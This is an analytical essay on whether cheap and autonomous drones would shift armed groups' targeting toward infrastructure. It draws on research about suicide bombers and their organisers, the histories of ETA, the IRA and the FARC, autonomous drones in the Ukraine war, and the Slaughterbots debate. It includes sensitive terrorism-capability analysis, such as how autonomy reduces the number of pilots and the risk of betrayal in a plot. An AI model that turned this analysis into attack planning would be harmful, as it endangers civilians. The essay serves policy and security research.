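If Horowitz is right, low prices alone would not be enough for groups to adopt drones, and groups with someone to teach them would adopt them first. But drones may require less change than suicide bombing did. A group that has long set off bombs from a distance does not need to change how it recruits, or what it believes it may ask of its members, to use drones. The older groups that were slow to adopt suicide attacks could adopt drones much faster.

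### Groups that had volunteers and refused

Horowitz counts ETA among the groups that failed to adopt suicide attacks, but there is evidence that its leaders chose not to. *Killing Without Dying* (Kalyvas and Sánchez-Cuenca, 2004) describes letters from the late 1990s that Spanish police intercepted. A member had offered to die in an attack on the king of Spain, whom ETA had tried to kill at least five times. An ETA leader replied that the organisation did not agree in principle with a militant blowing himself up in a car, and suggested an extremely dangerous shooting instead, from which the volunteer might just escape.

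Kalyvas and Sánchez-Cuenca think the most convincing reasons for refusing to use suicide attacks are practical. An ordinary attack would often achieve as much with less sacrifice. Many groups also depend on a wider community for money, shelter and recruits, and that community may not accept every method. Kalyvas and Sánchez-Cuenca suggest, with examples but without testing it, that the relationship between support and extreme tactics is U-shaped. Groups with very strong support, such as Hamas, can use these tactics, and so can groups that hardly depend on support, such as al-Qaeda. Groups in between, such as ETA and the IRA, have more to lose.

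The IRA once found a way to get the effect of a suicide attack without a volunteer. On 24 October 1990 it took hostage the family of Patsy Gillespie, who worked in the canteen of an army base, and forced him to drive a car full of explosives to a checkpoint. IRA members then set off the bomb by remote control, killing him. The method was still politically damaging. It sickened Catholics in Derry, whose support the IRA needed, and the organisation soon gave it up. The parallel with drones is limited, because much of the revulsion was at what the IRA had done to Gillespie, and a drone has no driver to coerce.

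How much a group that refused suicide attacks gains from drones therefore depends on why it refused. A group that objected to the suicide itself, as ETA's leader did, gains most, because a drone attack doesn't require one. A group whose supporters object to massacres gains little, since a drone that kills a crowd would offend them just as much. An attack on a power station might not offend them, but such groups never needed suicide volunteers to damage an economy. In July 1972, for example, the IRA set off 21 bombs in Belfast in one day and killed nine people. The republican leader Gerry Adams later wrote that the aim had been economic damage and that the IRA had given warnings.

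ETA's history also suggests how a cautious group might adopt drones. From 1985 it turned to car bombs because arrests and French cooperation with Spain had made shootings riskier for its members. A weapon its members could launch from a distance would have suited the same policy, but it would have replaced car bombs and shootings rather than suicide attacks.

### Volunteers were plentiful in a few places

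Someone who thinks willing attackers were scarce could reply that this evidence comes from unusual societies. By 2007, when Contexts published *Six Lessons of Suicide Bombers*, there had been more than 1,000 suicide attacks worldwide, almost all in nine countries. Berman and Laitin compared the deadliness of suicide attacks only among organisations that had carried out at least one, so their comparison cannot show how many other groups looked for a volunteer and found none.

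Two accounts suggest that the supply of willing attackers varies. Kalyvas and Sánchez-Cuenca argue that volunteers are unlikely to come forward unless repression is severe or the surrounding community is very poor, though the volunteers themselves need not be poor. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* uses case studies, surveys and experiments to argue that recruitment is easier in collectivist cultures, where people put the group's interests before their own. Neither shows that other places lacked willing people. Ten republican prisoners in Northern Ireland starved themselves to death for their cause in 1981, yet the IRA never sent a member on a suicide attack. The concentration of suicide attacks in nine countries may also reflect where groups faced strong armies and had supporters who would accept the tactic.

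The reply is still strong, because at least one organisation clearly wanted a suicide attacker and could not find one. In 2002 the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army in Colombia, planned to crash an aircraft into the presidential palace as Álvaro Uribe took office. None of its members volunteered, so it looked for a pilot among former members of a drug cartel and offered $2 million to the family of anyone who would do it, but police uncovered the plan. With a one-way drone, an organisation in that position would not have needed a suicide pilot. The FARC attacked the inauguration anyway, with bombs around the palace that killed seventeen people.

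## Whose motives chose the targets of suicide attacks

The FARC could not find anyone to die for its plan. Premise 2 also covers people who were willing to die. It holds that they wanted to kill enemies and would not have given their lives to damage a pipeline or a power station. This can be right only if bombers cared which target they died for and whoever chose the target took their wishes into account.

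### What failed bombers were like

Merari could not interview bombers who had died, so he studied Palestinians who had agreed to carry out a suicide attack but survived because they lost their nerve or Israeli forces caught them. He reported his results in *Driven to Death*, which McCauley and Moskalenko (2010) summarise and criticise in *Do Suicide Terrorists Have Personality Problems?*

Merari compared 15 would-be bombers with a control group of 12 militants who were in prison for other offences. He matched the groups by age, education, marital status, organisation and time spent in jail, so prison itself should not explain the differences between them. The participants took two tests that involved interpreting pictures and drawing, filled in a shortened personality questionnaire and spoke with a clinical psychologist fluent in Arabic.

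| Finding | Would-be bombers (15) | Control group (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidant-dependent personality | 60% | 17% |
| Depressive symptoms | 53% | 8% |
| Suicidal tendencies | 40% | 0% |
| Impulsive or unstable tendencies | 27% | 67% |
| Psychopathic tendencies | 0% | 25% |

An avoidant-dependent person is, roughly, someone who fears embarrassment and lets others make decisions. Merari's typical would-be bomber was sadder, more compliant and less impulsive than other militants. This profile does not fit well with the psychologically healthy volunteers Berman and Laitin relied on.

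The groups were very small. The 40 percent with suicidal tendencies were six people, and one more or fewer would have moved the figure by about seven percentage points. McCauley and Moskalenko also point out that everyone in the study was Palestinian, so the results may not hold elsewhere. They doubt the diagnosis too, because a personality disorder has to disrupt someone's life or cause distress, and none of the 15 had sought help. Extreme passivity also doesn't fit easily with Merari's finding that about half of the bombers had volunteered on their own initiative.

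Even if Merari is right, his findings do not support the claim about targets. Someone who wants to die, or who does what he is told, has no obvious reason to refuse to attack a pumping station. *Making Palestinian "Martyrdom Operations"/"Suicide Attacks"* (Merari, Fighel and colleagues, 2009) describes two volunteers whom the same organiser sent to attack inside Israel. One blew himself up in a house on the edge of a small village, killing a 65-year-old woman. The other blew himself up in a village grocery where the 63-year-old owner was alone. Merari and colleagues conclude that both men were mainly seeking their own deaths. This motive did change their targets, but only to whatever was nearest.

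The would-be bombers' accounts give the claim a little more support. Nine described the Israeli occupation as a very strong motive, and five said the same of revenge for a personal loss. Wrecking the occupier's power supply could satisfy someone angry at the occupation, but someone avenging a dead brother would probably want human victims.

### The wish to matter

Researchers have proposed many motives for suicide attackers, including honour, revenge, paradise, money for the family and pressure from friends. *Fully Committed* (2007), by the social psychologist Arie Kruglanski, Chen and colleagues, argues that a "quest for significance", the desire to matter in the eyes of one's group, underlies all of them. Humiliation, bereavement or the prospect of shame for refusing a mission can make people feel that they don't matter. An attack can also offer an ordinary person fame that he could not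 get in any other way. The paper quotes the sociologist Luca Ricolfi, who observed that an ordinary militant may die unknown, whereas a martyr leaves a testament and appears on posters and murals.

Webber, Kruglanski, Merari and colleagues looked for this motive in reports about attackers. They started with 781 cases from Merari's records, leaving out Iraq and Afghanistan, where information about individuals was scarce. They found usable details on 219 people, about four-fifths of them Palestinian or from other Arab groups. Coders looked for signs that an attacker had lost significance, such as a death in the family or a personal failure, or hoped to gain it, for example by becoming a martyr. They found one or both in 149 cases, with signs of gain alone in 91 and signs of loss alone in 37.

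The team also counted the signs for each attacker and compared the count with the number of casualties. After allowing for education, the correlation was 0.47 for people killed and 0.38 for people wounded, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Only the signs of gain, not those of loss, were related to casualties.

Webber and colleagues offer several explanations. People who want glory may try harder, or may volunteer for more important targets. Organisers may also assign them such targets because they seem likely to go through with the attack. The bombers' own motives would have shaped the choice of target only if they volunteered for it.

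The correlation may also arise because organisations publicise their martyrs more after deadly attacks. Most of the evidence of gain was a reported wish for martyrdom, and the team's sources included armed groups' own websites. All but one of the would-be bombers in Merari's interviews said that the organisers had written their testaments. Webber and colleagues found that deadlier attacks had not left more information about the attacker. But they could not tell how much of that information was the organisation's own propaganda, and they acknowledge that the media may have overstated the wish for martyrdom.

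The theory also gives little reason to expect bombers to avoid infrastructure. In this theory, people seek whatever their group honours, so if the group celebrates a man who died attacking a refinery, attacking a refinery is a way to matter. Leaders and supporters largely determine what the group honours.

### Organisers chose, and most of them wanted to live

Merari and his colleagues also interviewed 14 organisers of suicide attacks between 2002 and 2005. Five belonged to Hamas, five to Islamic Jihad and four to Fatah, and together they had prepared 52 successful or attempted attacks. All 14 said the local command had decided to use a suicide attack and had chosen its time and target. The organiser nearly always picked the city but often left the exact spot to the bomber. The Christian Science Monitor's *A suicide bomber's world* describes a similar division of labour in Islamic Jihad,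 where some members of the military wing specialised in choosing targets and volunteers carried out only the last phase.

Twelve of the 14 organisers admitted telling bombers to kill civilians at random. The other two, both from Fatah, said their targets were soldiers or violent settlers, although both had organised attacks on civilians in Israeli cities. All 14 said that a target had to be easy to reach, and none mentioned a moral limit.

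Organisers' accounts are not always reliable. Most insisted that recruits came to them unprompted, but court records for their recruits show that organisers had approached almost half of them. However, they had no obvious reason to lie about targets, since their admissions made them look worse.

Nine of the organisers said they would not carry out a suicide attack themselves. One said he was willing to fight but not to die in this way. So most of the people who chose the targets wanted to live, and their motives differed from the bombers'. Ward, in *What Do We Know about Suicide Bombing*, makes a related distinction, sorting research by whether it explains the individual bombers, the organisations that send them or the communities that support them.

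Hamas leaders gave strategic reasons for attacking civilians, such as forcing Israel to withdraw behind a wall, but they also wanted retaliation. The sociologist Bader Araj quotes a Hamas leader who said that the first suicide attacks avenged Goldstein's massacre in Hebron and treated Israelis as Israelis treated Palestinian civilians. A leader with this motive would want to kill civilians just as much if he had drones.

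Organisers also had to consider public opinion. McCauley and Moskalenko report that Merari tracked 82 polls of Palestinians from 1993 to 2009 and argued that armed groups needed public support to increase suicide attacks, although support alone was not enough. Attacks could strain that support. *There Are Many Reasons Why*, a 2002 article in the Middle East magazine MERIP, describes a large portrait of a bomber in his family's restaurant in Jenin. It also reports that, after weeks of Israeli incursions, some residents were angry that yet another bomber had given Israel an excuse to attack.

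Drones leave all of these motives in place but change which targets organisers can reach. If organisers chose crowded places partly because a bomber could get to them, drones give them more places to choose from, including more crowded places. Drones also give them more control, because a drone does not attack the first house it reaches instead of its assigned target.

### Why some groups did attack infrastructure

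Many armed groups attacked infrastructure long before they had drones. *Assessing Terrorist Motivations for Attacking Critical Infrastructure* (Ackerman, Abhayaratne and colleagues, 2007), a study for an American government laboratory, lists 1,874 attacks from 1933 to 2004. Its definition of infrastructure includes government buildings. When minor attacks are counted, embassies and consulates make up nearly half of the total, so there were far fewer attacks on power, fuel and water than it first appears.

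The seven most active groups in the data include the IRA, ETA, the FARC and the FLNC, a separatist movement in Corsica. None of the seven killed more than four people in any one attack on infrastructure. The IRA and ETA never sent a member on a suicide attack, and the FARC failed to find anyone willing to carry one out. The members these groups sent to attack infrastructure expected to survive.

Ackerman and colleagues conclude that ideology matters a great deal to a group's choice of targets, because it defines the group's enemy and what the group may legitimately attack. The FLNC wanted political and economic control of Corsica and tried to limit casualties. It carried out hundreds of attacks, mostly on property, and appears to have intentionally killed fewer than fifty people in twenty years. A group that believes it must punish an enemy population has much less reason to attack a power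 line instead of people.

The desire for support and publicity can also lead groups to attack infrastructure. In 1985 Chukaku-ha, a far-left Japanese group, disrupted the national railways, affecting about eleven million people. It opposed the government's plan to privatise the railways and wanted the support of their unions, so disrupting the railways was an obvious way to make its case. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the Philippines, attacked the power grid in the south in response to an army offensive, so a desire for revenge doesn't always lead to attacks on people.

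A building's importance to a society can also mislead analysts about why a group attacked it. In 2001, two Pakistan-based groups attacked India's parliament, which counts as infrastructure in the data. Ackerman and colleagues think the attackers wanted to kill members of parliament more than they wanted to stop the government from working.

Ackerman and colleagues chose their cases from groups that had carried out major attacks on infrastructure, so the cases cannot show why other groups did not attack it. They also present many of their conclusions as hypotheses that need testing.

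Two further studies weaken the missing premise that planners were eager to strike infrastructure and lacked only suitable recruits. In *Terrorism Targeting Industrial Chemical Facilities* (2007), Kosal, a member of Ackerman's team, found few attacks on chemical plants, and these appeared to be motivated by domestic politics. Riedman's *The Cold War on Terrorism* (2017) criticises American policy for assuming that terrorists want to attack the facilities a country most needs.

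### Volunteers who died attacking oil

Some suicide attackers did strike infrastructure. On 24 April 2004, attackers blew up three boats near the Basra and Khor al-Amaya oil terminals off southern Iraq. They killed two US Navy sailors and a Coast Guard member but damaged no tankers, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Terrorists attack Iraq's Persian Gulf terminals* (2004). One platform closed for two days, losing $110 million in revenue, according to Democracy Now!'s *Suicide Boat Bombers Attack Oil Terminals*. The Washington Times (2004) compared the attack to one on a French oil tanker off Yemen in 2002, which killed a crewman. In 2006 al-Qaeda sent suicide attackers against the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq, which drones and missiles struck in 2019.

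The Basra terminal carried 85 percent of Iraq's crude exports and was heavily protected, according to China Daily's *Al Qaeda statement claims Iraq boat attack* (2004). A statement in the name of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leading jihadist in Iraq, claimed the boat attack on the terminal, calling it "good tidings" and the attackers brothers. So some men were willing to die attacking an oil terminal, and an organisation was ready to honour them for it.

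Saboteurs frequently attacked Iraq's oil pipelines in the same period, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Suicide Boats Attack Iraqi Oil Installations in Gulf*. Insurgents therefore had reasons to damage the oil industry, and some volunteers were willing to die doing it. Insurgents used these volunteers against the terminal but generally not against the pipelines, which fits Berman and Laitin's point about well-guarded targets. If bombers had avoided the pipelines because they disliked economic targets, they should have avoided the terminal too.

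These few cases rule out the strongest form of the claim, that no bomber would die to attack infrastructure, but they cannot show how many other volunteers would have refused.

### The same attack with and without a volunteer

Suppose the leaders of an armed group want to destroy a guarded fuel depot because the government they are fighting depends on it. They first try with a volunteer, then with a drone.

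Finding a volunteer may take time. Merari and colleagues describe a Fatah organiser who had an explosive belt but no one to wear it. One candidate agreed, went home to say goodbye to his parents and never came back. Another agreed, changed his mind, offered to find a replacement, and finally said he would go once his sick mother had recovered. The organiser gave up on him. Merari and colleagues conclude that organisers who claimed to have far more volunteers than belts were not telling the truth, which counts against Berman and Laitin's view that recruiting was easy.

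In the imaginary case, the leaders eventually find a man who is afraid and wants his death to mean something. He may ask to attack soldiers instead of a depot, and the leaders must then persuade him, replace him or change the target. If he accepts, they film his testament, but he can still turn back on the way. Two-thirds of Merari's would-be bombers said they had hesitated after agreeing, and 36 percent of the 61 recruits in the court records abandoned the mission. Among recruits whom the organisers had approached, 56 percent dropped out, compared with 16 percent of those who had volunteered.

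Leaders who send a drone have the same enemy and the same reasons to attack the depot, but they don't depend on a frightened recruit who might ask for a different target to have a better death, or think about his mother on the way. A remote pilot could still refuse, though his own life is not at stake.

Leaders also lose propaganda value when a drone replaces a suicide attacker. The organisers Merari interviewed regarded the attacker's filmed testament mainly as propaganda that gave Palestinians an example to follow, frightened Israelis and showed the rest of the world how desperate and determined the Palestinians were. A *Director's Message* from the US National Institute of Justice describes posters, mass funerals, and streets and babies named after the dead. Kimhi and Even (2004), in *Who Are the Palestinian Suicide Bombers*, add that suicide attacks are especially frightening because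 the attacker means to die with his victims. A drone that burns a depot may impress people, but it doesn't prove that the group's members will die for the cause.

On this account, using a drone instead of a volunteer changes the target only if the volunteer would have insisted on attacking soldiers. Merari and colleagues report recruits who backed out because of fear, their families or the threat that Israel would demolish their homes, but none who objected to the type of target. This evidence is weak because the organisers were sending recruits to attack crowds, so none had been asked to die attacking a fuel depot. An organiser who knew that his recruits wanted revenge might also never have suggested such a target.

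Using drones could also change which targets a group chooses, because the attack no longer produces a martyr. A group that relied on the sacrifice for attention would have to get it from the damage, which could mean more deaths or a larger fire. It might instead keep sending people on missions where it wants a martyr and use drones for the rest.

### An attacker who answers to nobody

Merari's findings about organisers do not apply to someone acting alone. Only a few of the 2,937 suicide bombers from 1981 to 2008 acted without an organisation, so almost everything researchers know about suicide attackers concerns people sent by others. A lone actor chooses the target himself, so only his own motives affect the choice, and using a drone does not remove them.

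A drone allows a lone attacker who wants to survive to consider places that he could not attack in person without being killed or caught. He also has no recruits to inspire, so he does not need a martyr. However, if he wants recognition, he has to put his safety at risk, because an anonymous attack brings him none and taking credit helps the police to find him.

Some attackers who wanted to survive and avoid killing anyone chose infrastructure as their target and did not use drones. On Earth Day in 1990, the Earth Night Action Group cut power to nearly 95,000 customers around Santa Cruz, California. Ackerman and colleagues report that the blackout lasted two days and nearly killed a person who depended on a respirator. The group claimed responsibility, but the authorities never identified a suspect.

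## What autonomy adds to a piloted drone

An attacker does not have to die to use an armed drone, so premise 3 holds for the simplest remotely piloted model as well as the most advanced one. Premise 4 is about what a drone still needs from a pilot. The pilot must have skill, pay attention until the flight ends, and usually stay within a certain distance of the drone. The pilot can also refuse. The table shows which needs remain for each kind of drone.

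| What the attack needs | Remotely piloted drone | Pre-programmed drone | Fully autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone willing to die | No | No | No |
| A skilled pilot | Yes | No | No |
| Someone's attention during the flight | Yes | No | No |
| A person who has chosen the particular target | Yes | Yes | No |
| People to obtain, prepare and launch the drone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Software can also do part of the pilot's work, and the best figures on what autonomy adds come from drones of this kind. In Ukraine, a pilot often picks the target and software steers the last stretch. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, found that such drones were three to four times more likely to succeed than those without the software. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian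 position using only drones and ground robots*, which draws on the same research, gives a hit rate of 10 to 20 percent without the software and 70 to 80 percent with it. Units that had needed eight or nine drones for a target often needed one or two.

CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and with manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting good figures. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, says in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. Even if the true gain is half as large, a group with mediocre pilots would benefit a great deal. Benmelech and Berrebi found that older and better-educated suicide bombers failed less often. This software partly makes up for the same shortage of competent people.

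### Fixed places and moving people

A power station does not move, so a planner can choose it weeks before launch and the drone does not have to recognise anything on arrival. The cruise missiles of the 1980s already worked this way, as did the 13 drones that flew to Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. Premise 4 was therefore true for fixed facilities before any drone could select a target by itself.

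People choose the targets for Ukraine's long-range drones, and this has not prevented Ukraine from using them deep inside Russia. According to the Kyiv Independent, there is no chance that Ukraine will soon let these drones select their own targets, because they spend too long flying over Russian cities.

If removing the pilot were enough to make attacks on infrastructure more common, the increase should have begun when armed groups acquired pre-programmed drones, even without AI. A weapon that can choose its own target adds little to an attack on a refinery, because the planner has already chosen the target. Better software may make such attacks more reliable, and it could matter more for infrastructure that moves, such as oil tankers.

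Unlike infrastructure, people move, so an attacker has to find them, follow them and tell them apart from others nearby. Until recently, only a pilot watching a screen could do that. Full autonomy therefore adds most to attacks on people, whereas the argument about drones is that attacks on infrastructure should rise.

### One person and many drones

Autonomy probably matters more because it lets one person send many drones than because it saves a group from needing a pilot. Zachary Kallenborn, Gary Ackerman and Philipp Bleek write in *Swarming Terror* (2022) that a small cell could buy fifty drones fairly easily but would not have "50 hands to fly them". They cite an estimate by Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell that a pilot's chance of completing a mission drops sharply once they fly more than about four drones at a time. Euromaidan Press puts the limit for pilots in Ukraine at five, and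 suggests that AI could control hundreds.

A group can get around the limit in two ways. The first is to train more pilots, which a large organisation may manage, although coordinating a dozen of them is also difficult. Kallenborn and colleagues expect small groups to struggle with this and see almost no prospect of a small cell or lone actor managing it. The second is to obtain software that lets the drones coordinate with one another. One pilot could then fly many more drones, but such software requires technical abilities well beyond those needed for ordinary drones.

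Autonomy could also lower the risk of betrayal by reducing the number of people in a plot. If each pilot controls four drones, fifty drones need thirteen pilots. If each pilot has a 95 percent chance of staying loyal, the invented figure used earlier, the chance that none of the thirteen betrays the plot is about 51 percent. If software cut the number of people to two, it would be about 90 percent. On Berman and Laitin's account of why suicide attacks were rare, this may be the most important thing autonomy offers an armed group. Pre-programmed drones already provide much of this benefit in attacks on fixed places, so autonomy again adds mostly to attacks on people.

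In *A Plague of Locusts?*, Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2023) draw on research into terrorist innovation, suicide bombing, air power and unconventional weapons to assess the threat of terrorists using many drones. They treat the threat as a product of motivation and capability, and ask what sort of group would want many drones and what sort could use them. Their assessment is theoretical, and they call it preliminary. They had little evidence to work with. One of their main examples is the battle of Mosul, where an American general counted 12 Islamic State drones overhead at one point.

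They also doubt that capable groups would always choose drones. Affordable commercial models can carry only a few pounds, so a group would weigh them against other weapons, such as a truck bomb like the one that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995.

### What drones decide for themselves in late 2026

Two assessments of drone autonomy from 2025 now look too confident, at least about what armies will try. In June the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with AI still needed an operator to identify targets. Later that year the Kyiv Independent described full autonomy as still far off.

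CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists examined V2Us intercepted in October and November 2025 and found no way for an operator to have controlled them in flight. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators who studied the wreckage from this attack and several others believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the Zaporizhzhia deaths were the first Russia had inflicted with no human involved in the decision.

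Ukraine may have killed soldiers with fully autonomous drones earlier. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy disclosed a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers after their operators switched them to "Terminator mode". The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) says the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. The government in Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says it is unlikely to. Whether this was the first such use anywhere depends partly on the disputed case in Libya.

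In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 of its cheap Molniya-2 drones. According to CSIS, an operator picks the target and software can finish the flight. Russia also had ambitious plans for coordinated swarms, but these had produced no confirmed use in combat. Trench Art reports that in Ukraine's forces, AI guidance for the last part of the flight spread to short-range drones in 2025 and to mid-range ones in 2026.

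The decisions people make therefore depend on the type of drone. For most short-range drones, a person picks a specific vehicle or soldier to attack. For long-range ones, a person picks the location before launch. For the few that select their own targets, people decide where and when to send them and in effect accept whatever targets they find. American policy still requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force, and Ukraine bans drones from choosing human targets by themselves in the last stage of an attack. But Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that Ukrainian officials have been discussing with defence companies whether to loosen that ban.

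### Hitting the wrong thing

Software on a small drone can distinguish a tank from a person, but Bondar says in the same Kyiv Independent article that it cannot reliably distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. The Zaporizhzhia drone was apparently heading for a petrol station, but it hit a wall and the debris killed the three civilians.

In May 2025, according to CSIS, seven V2U drones left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked them. If that account is right, drones don't always give planners more control than human attackers do. Like one of the bombers in Merari's research, these drones attacked something closer than their assigned target, though for different reasons. A group that had sent them against a power station would have faced a political backlash for killing civilians without damaging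 the station.

A suicide bomber or a pilot can see when target information is wrong, for example when a convoy has left, but a pre-programmed drone cannot. A fully autonomous weapon might detect this, but it may then search for another target. This is one reason armies still value people in the loop. The problem affects attacks on infrastructure less than attacks on people because a fuel depot cannot leave or hide among civilians, although it might be empty when the drone arrives.

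An attacker who does not care whom the drone kills does not need it to tell people apart, though he still needs a working drone and sound information about where people will be. This indifference helps most in attacks on crowds. A group that wants to destroy a particular facility, or whose supporters would not forgive a massacre, does care what the drone hits.

### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

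In November 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risks, released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons. In it, militaries build tiny autonomous drones that kill individual people, and terrorists get hold of them and commit mass killings around the world. Russell told Breaking Defense that "the problem with full autonomy" is that it creates cheap weapons of mass destruction that an attacker can scale up. He was less worried about robotic tanks, which would still be expensive. If each weapon needs its own human supervisor, an attacker needs a thousand people to use a thousand weapons, but without supervisors the number is limited only by how many weapons the attacker can get.

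Paul Scharre had led the working group behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons and was by then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He answered the film within weeks in an article whose opening CNAS (2017) reprinted. He said a world of terrorist drone swarms would obviously be terrible, but called the film "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying the film also assumed that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence would exist, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He judged these assumptions to range from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

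Russell replied with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the writer Ariel Conn. In a passage of their reply in bitwrench's *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), they argued that treaties and trade restrain most states but not non-state armed groups, so an arms race in autonomous weapons would shift power towards those groups. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction, and they thought history contradicted Scharre's doubts about a ban.

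Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, observed that the two sides expected the same technology to lead to different futures. They disagreed as much about how governments, armies and terrorists would behave as about engineering. The attack on the Russian bases in Syria, and another by three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi-flagged tanker in the Red Sea, led Scharre to expect more such attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, eventually including swarms. He did not think non-state actors were likely to reach a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

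Nearly nine years later, the evidence on the four assumptions Scharre disputed is mixed. Governments now make small armed drones in enormous numbers, but they use them as ordinary weapons against armies, cities and infrastructure. Iran has supplied military drones to the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen. That weakens Scharre's third objection, though a state arming an ally is different from a cell stealing weapons. His doubts about terrorists' ability to coordinate large attacks have held up better. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) finds that human skill, not AI, has passed from war zones to armed groups so far.

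### The argument returns in 2026

Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, revived the mass-destruction argument in the online magazine AI Frontiers in July 2026. Choussat (2026) argues that competition between drones and drone defences pushes states towards ever more autonomous weapons, and that the result will be a new class of weapon of mass destruction. He grants that armies still need human pilots, because only people can reliably make a battlefield drone avoid its own side, cope with decoys and damage well-protected equipment. But he thinks that killing civilians at random requires much less judgement, and that ethics and the military's other priorities are a bigger obstacle to such weapons than engineering.

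Choussat expects the main users to be weaker states that want a non-nuclear deterrent. Great powers would gain only a little. Terrorists might obtain the weapons later by smuggling or from a state sponsor. He thinks cheap swarms will eventually be available to everyone, and that whether governments prepare matters much more than whether this takes five, ten or fifteen years.

Several readers who replied to the article online doubted its claims about terrorists. One wrote that building such a weapon might be "mostly" engineering, but very hard engineering that would need many rounds of testing. Terrorist groups have few talented engineers, and intelligence services watch them closely. Another thought that organisations such as Hezbollah might manage it because they have some of a state's resources, but they also have territory and leaders that an enemy can strike in return. Others observed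 that anyone who wants to kill people at random has simpler means, and that producing thousands of drones would be hard to hide. The difficulty of hiding production supports Choussat's own view that states would come first. One reader suggested that weak states would hold such weapons for defence, because drones in Ukraine and Iran had been much better at denying ground than at projecting power.

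Choussat answered that terrorists would not have to develop autonomous drones themselves. Once several militaries made them in quantity, some would reach armed groups as guns and munitions do now. He pointed to the Houthis, who use one-way attack drones that were once expensive for a state to develop. His answer is reasonable over the long run, but it means the danger depends on what states produce and give away. It also fits organisations with sponsors and territory better than small cells.

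In the same exchange, one reader argued that the systems people need to survive are easier targets than the people themselves. Choussat replied that swarms have a shock value for terrorists that damage to a water treatment plant does not. If he is right, attackers who want to frighten a population would use better drones against people, and there would be much less reason to fear a surge in attacks on utilities. Neither offered evidence of which targets such groups prefer.

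### What is still in short supply

Autonomy reduces the need for pilots, but other needs remain and some grow. Somebody has to make the software work outside a demonstration. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two Ukrainian drone companies, told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy would already be feasible in a one-off display, but that mass deployment was nowhere in sight. The same article describes a trial in western Ukraine in which a cheap drone had to find a parked car using pictures from a reconnaissance aircraft worth about a million dollars. Light rain blurred the drone's camera, and it wandered off course for about twenty minutes before finding the car. Unlike a company with a training ground, which can repeat the test, a cell in hiding may get only one chance.

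Russia's experience suggests that even a country with autonomous drones still needs a lot of human labour. The Molniya began with volunteers in garages, which shows that useful designs need not come from large firms. But according to CSIS, the state then paid for mass production, while soldiers at the front gave constant feedback. One volunteer network has trained thousands of drone operators, typically over two to three months. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, including those in civilian work. An armed group may need only a few such people, but it still has to find people it can trust and train them.

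This may be why people still travel for drone training. Kempkey and colleagues cite reports that operatives linked to Latin American drug cartels joined Ukraine's foreign volunteers to get it. They think more capable AI will probably help attackers plan, but that the physical work of an attack will remain a major barrier. The need for secrecy is another barrier. Kallenborn and colleagues list bulk purchases of drones and an interest in software for managing several at once among the signs police should look for, so preparing for a large attack might expose it.

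Operation Spiderweb gives some idea of how much preparation a large attack far from friendly territory takes. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones launched from inside Russia, and damaged or destroyed a number of bombers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the operation took a year, six months and nine days from the start of planning, and that it used 117 drones with a corresponding number of operators. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads a Ukrainian organisation that trains drone pilots, said in Euromaidan Press that the drones used AI mainly to stay stable and to support the operators.

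Ukraine's security service had money, engineers, wartime experience and government backing, and it still relied on human pilots. A smaller attack on a closer target would need far fewer resources. Software has improved since then, so a similar operation might now need fewer pilots, but people would still have to spend months secretly moving equipment into a hostile country.

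## What drone strikes on infrastructure have achieved

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked bombers at military air bases. The argument about drones predicts more attacks on power stations, refineries and pipelines because many of these sites are lightly guarded (premise 5). But attackers gain little from hitting a lightly guarded site unless the damage matters. Since 2019, states and the forces they support have struck infrastructure often enough to show how much these attacks can disrupt and how quickly the owners recover.

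### Why infrastructure is a tempting target

Large refineries and power stations produce more cheaply than small ones, so companies have concentrated much of their production in a few places. Stein (2026), a Dallas investor, argues in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* that cheap drones have made this concentration a weakness. He notes that a drone often costs less than $50,000, while damage to a refinery can cost millions. He thinks companies should consider spreading production over smaller sites, which would cost more to run but give an attacker less to gain from hitting any one.

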